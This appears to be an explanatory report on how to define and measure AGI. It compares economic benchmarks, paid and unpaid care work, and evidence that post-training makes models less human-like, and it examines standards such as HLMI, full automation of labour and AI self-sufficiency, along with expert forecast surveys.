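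A skill can also be on the list but barely tested. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matches 21 public benchmarks to the activity "Assisting and Caring for Others", including HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model could do very well on both without comforting anyone. Likewise, for nurses, GDPval includes only work they can do on a computer, such as writing up clinical notes.

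The benchmarks omit much work that would be essential in an economy run by machines. GDPval has no tasks that are physical or require people to communicate with each other. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, teamwork and projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring. A model could get full marks on both without being able to harvest a crop or repair a power line.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Robots and language models together can do tasks that take up about 80% of working time. The rest is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. Current robots can do little of a nurse's work, even in very controlled surroundings. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, so most of what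 they can do would not yet meet HLMI's requirement that machines be cheaper than workers.

### Paid and unpaid care

When a nanny reads a child a bedtime story, the nanny's wages count towards GDP. When a parent does the same work, GDP leaves it out as household production, which is unpaid work at home such as cooking, cleaning and looking after one's own children. If two neighbours stopped reading to their own children and each paid the other $20 to do it instead, GDP would rise by $40, although the children would hear no more stories than before.

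The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that including household production would have raised GDP by 37% in 1965 and 23% in 2014. The share fell as more women took paid jobs and spent less time on unpaid work. Britain's Office for National Statistics valued unpaid household services at £1.24 trillion in 2016, about 63% of GDP. The two agencies use different methods, so the gap between their figures does not show that British families do far more unpaid work.

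These values depend heavily on how statisticians price an hour of unpaid work. The American estimate uses the wage of a general domestic worker, so an hour of reading to a child gets the same value as an hour of vacuuming. This roughly measures the cost of hiring someone to do the work, but not what the child would lose if a stranger did the reading.

A benchmark that uses GDP and wages to choose its tasks makes the same distinction between paid and unpaid work. The table shows how different standards would treat the two readers.

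| Standard | Parent's reading | Nanny's reading |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Not counted | Not counted, because childcare is not mostly digital |
| Remote Labor Index | Not counted | Not counted, because it is not remote work |
| Test of all paid work, weighted by wages | Not counted | Counted in proportion to pay |
| Every human task | Required | Required |

A wage-weighted test of all paid work would give very little weight to a nanny's reading to a child. If childcare earned 1% of all wages and reading aloud made up 2% of childcare, the weight of reading would be 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. A machine that could do every other paid task perfectly but could not read to a child would score 99.98%, though it would fail a standard that requires every human task.

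HLMI is slightly easier to meet than the standard in the last row of the table. A machine might qualify even though it isn't the child's parent, but it would still need every skill that a nanny has.

Tests can include unpaid tasks. OpenAI's LifeVal, for example, measures how well models handle difficult everyday tasks that people bring to AI outside work. But unpaid tasks have no wages to weight them by, so a score that combined them with paid tasks would need another basis, such as the time people spend on them.

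Critics are therefore right that economic standards requiring every human task count skills an automated economy would not need. Their objection applies to wage-weighted tests only to the extent that people pay for care. Spending on care can change for reasons unrelated to production. If more parents hired nannies, reading to children would gain weight in the test, even if farms and factories ran as before.

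## Do skill at imitation and skill at work rise together?

The two skills rise together up to a point. Larger models that know more are better at many kinds of work and at predicting what groups of people will say. But the training that turns a model into a useful assistant makes the model itself behave less like a person.

Skill at imitation and skill at work may both come from general ability. Predicting how people will vote or gamble requires knowledge of the world and of people, as does most office work. If this hypothesis is right, bigger and newer models should be better at simulating people, and their simulation scores should rise along with their scores on tests of knowledge.

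The rival hypothesis is that training a model for useful work makes it behave less like a person. Employers want answers that are correct, polite and consistent, but people make mistakes, get annoyed and disagree with each other. If the hypothesis is right, the model's resemblance to people should fall most on questions where people err or disagree. A weak model trained on human behavior might also imitate people better than a strong one trained for work.

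Both could be true, because developers build a model in stages. First they train a base model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Then, in post-training, they teach the model to follow instructions, reason step by step and give answers that users like.

### Predicting how groups answer

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into one test of how well models predict a group's answers. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model reads a multiple-choice question and a description of the group, then predicts what share of the group chose each option.

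The score compares the model's prediction *Q* with people's real answers *P* and with a uniform guess *U*, which gives every option the same share:

*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*))

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B. The uniform guess, 50% each, is off by 0.3. A model that predicts 70% and 30% is off by 0.1 and scores 67. A model that predicts everyone will choose A is off by 0.2 and scores 33, although it picked the more popular answer. A model that predicts 40% and 60% is off by 0.4, more than the uniform guess, and scores −33. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset, because its distance on a single question is zero when people split evenly, and the score can't be calculated by dividing by zero.

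Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. These models are now several generations old, so the pattern matters more than how high the scores are.

Bigger models did better, but within a family, scores rose by roughly the same number of points each time the size was multiplied by a given factor, so each further gain takes a much larger model. Extra reasoning hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason at length first, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that long deliberation is too rational to match people's quick judgments.

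For eight of the models, they also compared SimBench scores with scores on other tests:

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with SimBench |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 0.86 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 0.71 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 |

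This supports the first hypothesis, at least for work that depends on broad knowledge. The low figure for mathematics may mean that specialised skills are less closely related to simulating people, but eight models are too few to be sure. The true correlation could be from about −0.3 to 0.9 for mathematics, and from 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions post-trained to follow instructions. On questions where nearly everyone agrees, this training added up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at a level equivalent to a three-to-one split between two options. On the most divisive questions, the trained models did worse than the base models. The training helped models do what the question asked, but also made them concentrate their predictions on too few answers.

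Models also did poorly at predicting human traits that developers try to train out of models. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess at predicting how people answer questions about manipulating others or believing conspiracy theories. Models predicted people's stated opinions better than their choices in gambles and moral dilemmas.

### What training for usefulness does

SimBench tested the two kinds of model slightly differently. The trained models stated their predictions as percentages, while Hu and colleagues took the base models' predictions from the probability each model gave to each possible answer. A trained model may therefore be good at describing what people would do without behaving that way itself.

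*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) looks at behavior more directly. The researchers, who had also built Centaur, assembled Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They compared base models with their post-trained versions in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, scoring each model as they had scored Centaur, by the probability it gave to people's actual responses.

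The base model predicted people better than its further-trained versions in almost every comparison. On average, training to follow instructions worsened the fit by 0.11 standard deviations, training to reason by 0.14 and training to handle images by 0.07. The fit worsened most in experiments on reasoning and language. Overconfidence cannot fully explain this, because a model that had only become overconfident would still pick the most common human response as often as before, and these models picked it less often.

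Newer base models predicted people better than older ones, as the first hypothesis implies, but the loss from post-training also grew. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training was 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are still small, and newer assistants are not necessarily worse at predicting people than older ones, since they start from better base models. The study also covers only models whose base versions are public, so it cannot show whether the same has happened to the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

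Part of the reason is that people may want an assistant to answer differently from how they would answer themselves. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, express this mathematically. Let *p*(*y*) be the share of people who would give answer *y*, and let *r*(*y*) measure how much people like that answer. If a model starts out answering exactly as people do, training it on their preferences moves it towards

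*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where a smaller β means stronger training. Suppose 70% of people would give a short answer and 30% a long one, and the training gives long answers four times the weight of short ones. The weights become 0.7 and 1.2, so the model gives long answers 63% of the time. People prefer its answers, but it no longer answers as they do.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on two small models, using only answers that people had written and voted on. Giving popular answers more weight made the models worse at predicting answers they had not seen, as did favouring unpopular answers or assigning the same weights at random. The decline therefore came from favouring some human answers over others, regardless of which ones. Preferences could in principle make a model more human if they corrected its differences from people, but Yuan and colleagues found no consistent evidence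 of this in three widely used datasets.

Training on human behavior can reverse much of the loss. Yuan and colleagues got the largest and most consistent recovery by training models directly on people's answers. Persona prompts changed the average style but restored less of the variation between people. Centaur also kept its advantage in unfamiliar experiments when Binz and colleagues tested it on new tasks from Psych-201.

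Small models trained to imitate people can even beat much more capable ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 21.4 million human interactions. It came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 simulation tasks, more than any single leading model did. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports similar results for a model with 9 billion parameters that simulates the users of AI systems:

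| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | MIMESIS-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserLLM | 64.9 | 67.0 | 93.3 |
| MirrorBench | 56.8 | 51.7 | 74.4 |
| Humanual-Chat | 29.6 | 33.1 | 53.0 |
| SimArena-Doc | 78.1 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Sotopia-Hard | 70.4 | 70.9 | 66.4 |

The small model won all four tests of simulated conversation, though only narrowly on SimArena-Doc. It lost on Sotopia-Hard, a test of social skills. General ability still seems to matter when a task requires handling a difficult social situation as well as sounding like a person.

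Greater ability can make a model worse at simulating people. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), leading models that played students predicted that the students would be able to answer every question about what they had read. A teacher who tested a lesson on these models would conclude that everyone had understood it. Models with more human-like memories were better at predicting which documents would help real learners.

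It is less clear whether training a model to be more human-like harms its work. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) found that this training lowered a very small model's scores for following instructions and answering questions about a text. On two other tests, small models trained this way did better than models trained to be less human-like.

The first hypothesis fits what models can predict about people, and the second fits how the models behave after post-training. This difference also helps explain why GPT-4.5 could beat real people in the Turing test with a persona prompt but lost most of its games without one. It could produce human-like conversation but didn't do so by default.

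### An uneven profile

If general ability drives both skills, measuring it separately would help. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It divides human thinking into ten components worth 10 points each, based on a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests.

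| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and writing but none for storing new memories, such as the name of someone introduced the day before. People often work around this by giving a model long documents each time. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this can make a model look more general than it is, and that it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

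Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total score can hide a serious weakness. A model could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. If they had multiplied the component scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would have scored zero. The total also hides superhuman strengths, because a model better than every mathematician would still get only 10 points for mathematics.

This score measures neither imitation nor work. The test doesn't penalise a model for calculating faster than a person, as a test of imitation would, and it leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues say their subject is human-level AI, which they distinguish from "economy-level AI".

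On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but other tests show rapid progress since GPT-5. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must work out. When it came out in spring 2026, the top models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The model was more efficient than the human benchmark on 96% of levels and took about half as many actions as people, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

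The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that memory still matters a lot. The consulting firm Forrester adds in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that what Astra learned during the test did not last beyond the session. A person who solved the puzzles would remember something about them the next day.

Models have also become very good at recognising human writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time. It named the right author for 55% of them, with no list of candidates and no web access. Probably no human expert could do this. The skill depends on the model having seen an author's other writing during training, and it fails for people who have published little.

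Across 61 models, accuracy at telling human work from AI work correlated at 0.94 with general capability. But the same study found that machine writing is still very recognisable. In a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 identified 96.5% of the fully AI-generated texts and did not mistake any human prose for a machine's. Most of those AI texts were probably not meant to fool anyone. Even so, models have become much better at recognising how people write, but they still don't write that way by default.

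### Is AI a strange intelligence?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think it is a mistake to place AI systems on a scale from below human to above human. They build on the work of Susan Schneider, who calls chatbots "savant" systems because they far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others. Schneider points out that developers would have to make such a system worse at some things for it to match a normal person.

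Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless goals and environments, and they see no neutral way to decide how much each should count. For any formula that gives a single score, there will be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. Economic benchmarks have a similar problem weighting tasks, though wages provide one basis for the weights.

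They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence". An image classifier, for example, may recognise thousands of objects but fail on a picture altered in ways no person can see. This failure doesn't prove that the system is unintelligent, just as optical illusions don't prove that people are. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with a high IQ in people. They predict that AI will become very capable without ever being human-like overall.

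Some evidence supports this view. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how models and people chose what to practise in a learning game. Every model differed from its closest human match significantly more than people differed from theirs. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their learning scores above human level.

The usual reply is that skills overlap enough for a rough comparison. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two sisters. If one composes better music and the other writes better novels, nobody can say which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other is better at two thousand, calling them equal is silly. To judge AI's practical effects, we need to know only whether machines are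 overtaking people at important skills.

This reply gets stronger as machines improve. If a machine is at least as good as a person at every skill and better at some, it scores higher under any set of positive weights. If it is worse at only a few skills, it still scores higher unless those skills have very large weights. The dispute is then about whether those skills matter, which people can discuss without an exact scale of intelligence.

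Another reply is based on the "general factor" in human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor accounts for much of the variation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes on his blog that Sarah Constantin used this finding against a critic who denied that "superintelligence" was a coherent idea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that a pattern found in one species may not hold for machines.

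Among language models, some quite different skills do seem to improve together, as shown by the correlations of 0.94 in SimBench and in Desai and colleagues' study. This makes it reasonable to rank one model above another, but it doesn't mean that a model's strengths and weaknesses resemble a person's, which is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main point.

### The Turing trap

If AI's strengths differ from ours, trying to copy people may be a poor way to make it useful. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that it may also be dangerous. Workers lose wages and bargaining power when a machine substitutes for them in work they already do, but if it helps them do something new, they remain necessary and can demand a share of the gains. The trap is that people who lose their economic power also lose the political power they would need to improve their position.

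"The Turing Trap" uses Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, to illustrate the limits of copying. Suppose Daedalus had built machines that did every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had a life of leisure, but they would still have had only clay pots and bloodletting. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. About 60% of workers are now in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

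Copying people can also be harder than surpassing them at something else. Brynjolfsson notes that evolution equipped people to comfort a baby or pick the ripest blueberry, while it is easier to build machines that detect X-rays or scan billions of web pages. Yet imitation tempts researchers because human performance shows that the task is possible, and managers because they can replace one worker at a time without reorganising the business. American tax law also encourages it by taxing labour more heavily than equipment.

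Brynjolfsson's argument is mainly about replacing workers, and a machine can do that without resembling them, as the toaster shows. The Daedalus example also assumes the machines can do only existing jobs. If they could do research too, they might have invented antibiotics, so automation need not limit an economy to its old products.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb questioned the line between replacing workers and helping them, objecting that "one person's substitute is another's complement", according to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap*. A translation program, for example, may take work from a translator but let a shopkeeper who speaks only one language sell abroad. Brynjolfsson accepted that the line is blurry but maintained that the overall direction matters and that policy can change it.

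The objection holds only while there are workers for the technology to help. If machines could also run the shop, the translation program would no longer make the shopkeeper's labour more valuable. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could still share its output widely, but thinks people would have little power to stop those who controlled the machines from changing how it was shared.

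## Which human skills would an automated economy not need?

An economy run by machines could do without much of today's work, including commuting, staff training and reading to children, but far fewer of the skills behind it. For example, factories would still need hoses reconnected, which takes some of the same dexterity as tucking in a blanket.

### The argument in steps

The case against standards that require every human skill has three premises and a conclusion:

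1. Some work exists only because people are the workers or the customers.
2. Machines could keep production going and growing without that work.
3. A standard that covers everything people do also requires that work.
4. Machines could therefore take over all of production and still fall short of the standard.

Reading a bedtime story is a good example of a skill an automated economy would not need, because many people do it and no factory depends on it. AI Impacts makes a similar point with diners who prefer a human waiter.

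The conclusion is only that a standard *could* lag behind production. Whether it does depends on the order in which machines acquire skills. If they learn to read to children before they learn to repair power lines, requiring the reading causes no delay. Progress so far seems to have followed roughly that order. Machines can already produce a story and a convincing voice, but they are much worse at handling physical objects, which is also necessary for production.

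The definition of HLMI also excludes aspects of a task where being human is itself the advantage, so a child's wish for a human reader doesn't count against a machine. The argument therefore applies only to a fairly small set of skills, those that are hard to automate, have no use in production, and involve more than just being human. Calming a frightened child may be one of them, since an economy with no human staff would have little use for it.

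4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) argues that a technology could make human intelligence uneconomic without covering every human ability, just as word processors changed offices without doing all the work of a 1960s office. This supports the critics. But the essay predicts such a technology because many intellectual tasks seem to go together. If the ability to calm a child comes with those other skills, machines would meet the stricter standard at about the same time as the looser one.

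### Three meanings of "not needed"

Someone who says that an economy doesn't need certain work might mean that production would continue without it, that the owners of the machines could do without it, or that nobody wants it. The argument relies on the first meaning.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes what production without human labour might look like. AI and dexterous robots would extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots, build factories and power plants, and produce the chips to train more AI. None of these tasks requires childcare skills. The industrial base could double many times without a shortage of human workers holding it back.

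Even if the owners of the machines no longer needed anyone's labour, they might still depend on workers' savings to help pay for new machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out that rapid automation can therefore reduce its own funding by cutting wages. It uses the term "breakaway" for the point at which income from machines is enough to finance further automation.

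Suppose that maintaining and extending the machines costs $30 billion a year, and that everyone saves a quarter of their income. Workers earn $40 billion and owners earn $80 billion, so together they save the $30 billion needed. If automation eliminates wages but raises the owners' income only to $100 billion, savings fall to $25 billion, which is $5 billion too little. Once the owners earn $120 billion, they can pay for the machines alone.

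Owners may also need customers. *The Autofac Era* assumes that the economy will go on serving human consumers, partly because without AGI "humans are the only source of wanting stuff". On this view, a factory that makes prams has no reason to run if there are no parents. The point is sound but limited, because a customer only has to want the pram and be able to pay for it, not read to the baby. The owners could also be the customers themselves.

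Bedtime reading is clearly needed in the third sense, because children want it. The table compares it with other work in an economy where machines run the factories.

| Work | Does production need it? | Do the machines' owners need it? | Does anyone want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a power line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driving staff to a factory | No | No | No |
| Reading to an owner's child | No | Yes | Yes |
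| Reading to someone else's child | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows involve the same skill. A standard based on production would leave it out in both cases, even though it could still have value to the families concerned.

### Sorting today's work

Today's work falls roughly into three groups:

- Making goods and machines includes mining, manufacturing, power generation, research and repairs.
- Keeping human workers able to work includes job training, commuting and the child care that frees parents for their jobs.
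- Serving people for their own sake includes entertaining them, comforting them and reading to them at bedtime.

Many jobs belong to more than one group. When a nanny reads to a child for an hour, it frees the parents to work and also pleases the child. If the parents no longer had jobs, only the second reason would remain. A school likewise trains future workers and teaches children things worth knowing whether or not they ever work. Brynjolfsson notes that a radiologist has 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, including comforting a worried patient. Work therefore has to be sorted by what each hour is for, because a single job can serve several purposes.

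Machines would have to learn how to make goods and other machines, but they could make much of the work of supporting human workers unnecessary without learning to do it. For example, if an office closes because its work has been automated, the commute to it doesn't need to be automated.

Deciding which goods count as production is harder. Farms exist because people eat, so an economy that served only machines would need few of them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a standard that requires only what machines need for themselves. Under this standard, AI is "self-sufficient" if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

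That standard leaves out nannies, farms and hospitals, but is still very demanding. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the AI population would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. When a material ran out, the AI systems would have to find a substitute, which would eventually require new scientific discoveries.

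In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology for Understanding AI, debate whether this is likely to happen soon. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, asked how chip and energy production could be separated from the rest of the economy, since both depend on thousands of components. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of the remaining physical work at about the same time, as language models did with coding, essays and conversation. If so, the exact boundary between chip and energy production and the rest of the economy matters less, because robots that could do the mining and repairs could probably do much of the farming too.

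Premise 2 also depends on leaving care out of "production". If production includes everything people pay for, losing the nanny's services would reduce it. The premise is more plausible as a claim about growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. A nanny's work may be supplementary in this sense even if it is valuable.

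### A score of 55% and a score of 99%

Suppose people spend 55 of every 100 hours of work, paid and unpaid, on making goods and machines. They spend another 25 on keeping workers able to work and 20 on serving people for their own sake. A test gives each hour the same weight and scores three machines:

| | Making goods and machines (55 hours) | Keeping workers able to work (25 hours) | Serving people (20 hours) | Score | Can it run production without people? |
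|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55% | Yes |
| Machine B | 54 | 0 | 0 | 54% | No |
| Machine C | 54 | 25 | 20 | 99% | No |

Machine A fails almost half the test but can run production. Machine B misses one hour of the test, a repair to the cooling system that every chip factory relies on, so production stops when that system breaks down. Machine C can read to children, train staff and comfort the sick, but it can't do that repair either, so production still stops.

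Wherever the pass mark on this test is set, Machine C passes if Machine A does. If hours are used to measure value, all three machines meet OpenAI's standard of doing "most economically valuable work", but none meets HLMI's standard of doing every task. For someone who wants to know when machines can run production, OpenAI's definition could therefore be met too early and HLMI's too late.

Lee expects that for many tasks a robot will do 99% of the work but need a person nearby for the rest. His examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling through tight spaces to connect cables. Such work is spread all over the world, so a mine in Chile would need someone on site. Cotra suggested that a large AI population might need only thousands of people among its millions of robots. Lee thought it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions of people.

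Some vital work is also easy to leave off a list of tasks. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories could take decades, because particular workers know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies would have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge. She also expects more capable systems to work out what is missing by reading and experimenting. Lee's example is still a problem for benchmarks built from general job descriptions, which are unlikely to mention an individual machine's settings.

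However, a missing hour stops production only if there is no other way to get the result. Lee accepts that if an AI population needed only a thousand robot bodies, it could manage with ones that broke down every week by continually replacing them. People could also fill the gap. Cotra describes a halfway stage in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively, though he hopes people would refuse.

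Machine B with one human helper could therefore produce as much as Machine A, but the helper could stop production by walking out.

### Farm machinery and changing weights

The weights in the example describe work before machines take over. Afterwards the weights would change, as they did when machines transformed farming.

*ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, uses the history of farming to question OpenAI's definition of AGI. More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture, and far fewer do now. Yet it would be odd to say that farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because farming is now such a small part of the economy.

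Suppose farming makes up 60% of all work in a country before machines arrive. The machines make food cheap, but people don't eat much more of it, so most farm workers move to other jobs and farming shrinks to 2% of the economy. The same machines can do 60% of the work if we weight jobs by their share of the old economy, but 2% if we weight them by their share of the new one.

ParrotRobot prefers to weight work by its value after the economy has adjusted. On this reading, AI meets OpenAI's definition if it can still do more than half of the valuable work then, so most income would go to AI and much less than half to human labour.

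Another commenter in the thread disagreed, arguing that something's share of a future economy can be a poor measure of its importance. Suppose someone in 1800 asks people in 2025 what share of their economy farm machinery makes up. The share is tiny, as it is for top hats, so the person wrongly concludes that neither will matter much. The commenter also worried that, under the new weights, an AI that could do all remote work for almost nothing might not count as AGI if human hands remained valuable.

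ParrotRobot replied that people in that future would not say AGI had arrived, because they could see that machines couldn't do most of what people did. The old weights also have a problem, because ordinary software would meet the definition if it gradually took over half of today's tasks over fifty years, even though nobody would feel that anything had suddenly arrived.

Both sides have a point, because the two sets of weights measure different things. The old weights show how much of the work people do now will pass to machines, which matters to anyone choosing a career. The new weights show how much people will still have to do afterwards. Neither set shows whether production could continue without people.

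Farm machines fail that last test whatever weights are used. Taking away all of agriculture's machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, according to Planned Obsolescence, but taking away all the people would cut them by 100%. Even the 60% in the example includes work the machines do only with a driver.

The new weights strengthen the critics' complaint. Suppose Machine A takes over production, so goods become very cheap and the work of supporting human workers disappears. If people then spend 10% of their money on goods and 90% on personal services from other people, Machine A's score drops from 55% to 10%, even though it has lost none of its abilities and runs every mine and factory. Bedtime stories and similar services now count for much more.

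Spending might not move that far, depending on how much people will want other people to do things that machines can also do. *What will remain for people to do* treats that as a serious possibility. It defines AGI as machines that do every economically useful task more productively than people, and asks what paid work would be left for humans.

Under a standard based on economic value, a machine's score can also rise because the economy changes, even if the machine stays the same. Togelius (2024) imagines taking a language model to the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. The model could give advice but could not milk cows, harvest wheat or build a boat, and a poor farming economy can support only a few advisers. The skills of language models have become valuable fairly recently.

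### What if nobody knows the future weights?

The drawback of weights based on the future economy is that nobody knows what they will be. Forecasters would have to predict which jobs people will do after AI has changed the economy in order to decide whether AI has changed it enough.

Waiting and measuring the work as it changes creates another problem. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* considers testing AI on the public lists of requested changes that many software projects keep. As AI improves, it completes the requests it can handle and leaves those it can't, so its success rate on open requests could stay near zero however good it became. The newsletter calls such milestones "self-polluting" and predicts the same problem with freelance job sites. Counting the completed requests that AI handled without help is a partial solution. It measures the combined effect of widely used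 tools but can't test a new model.

Freezing the weights avoids having to predict them. *Forecasting AI Progress* used the tasks in the O\*NET database and the performance of workers in 2019, and it told respondents to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans. Second Thoughts also considered freezing a set of software requests, but judged it impractical because the people who would normally accept or reject the changes can't be held fixed too, and because solutions might leak into the data used to train later models.

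A frozen test also cannot show directly whether AI could do jobs that don't exist yet. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this may not matter much, because a system that could do all current remote work would probably have enough general ability to learn new jobs as they appeared. They contrast this with electronic calculators, which replaced human calculators but could not do the new jobs those workers took after learning other skills.

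This is a reasonable expectation for AI that can do nearly everything, as long as it hasn't just been trained to pass the test. It is less convincing for a system like Machine A, which scores 55% and has no skill at serving people. New human jobs would probably appear in the areas where that machine is weak.

Cotra's self-sufficiency standard needs no weights, because its only criterion is whether machines could carry on without people. Its weakness is that nobody can test it by removing all the people. The standard depends on what companies have built as well as on what AI can do, so capable AI would fail it if people were still building all the power stations by hand. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage, because she expects companies to automate quickly once they can. Forecasters estimating HLMI, by contrast, are told to ignore adoption.

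### How wording changes forecasts

The gap between researchers' forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor shows how much the choice of standard can matter. These are the years by which the combined forecasts in each survey gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

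Each person received one of the two questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on LessWrong, Grace originally meant "task" to include whole occupations. If "task" is read that way, the gap between the two groups' answers makes no sense as a forecast about machines.

The gap was much smaller for early dates. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

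Grace and colleagues first asked the occupations group about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to master. Thinking about the hardest job may have led these respondents to give later dates. Grace and colleagues told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

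Work that people want from other people does not seem to explain the late dates. In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in science (77) as the last to be automated, followed by health professions, management and the arts. Child care falls in a category outside the top five. Respondents were mostly thinking of work that a machine-run economy would need, at least to keep growing.

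The forecasts depended even on how the question was asked. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, while others gave its probability by certain fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The published forecasts combine both sets of answers.

The latest of these surveys took place more than three years ago. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts for its definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work but compares AI with professionals at the 90th percentile. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the typical expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions,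 was 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100. Including it gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so even odds would fall somewhere between those years.

The panel may also have underestimated the speed of progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. In May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about twice the figure when the survey began.

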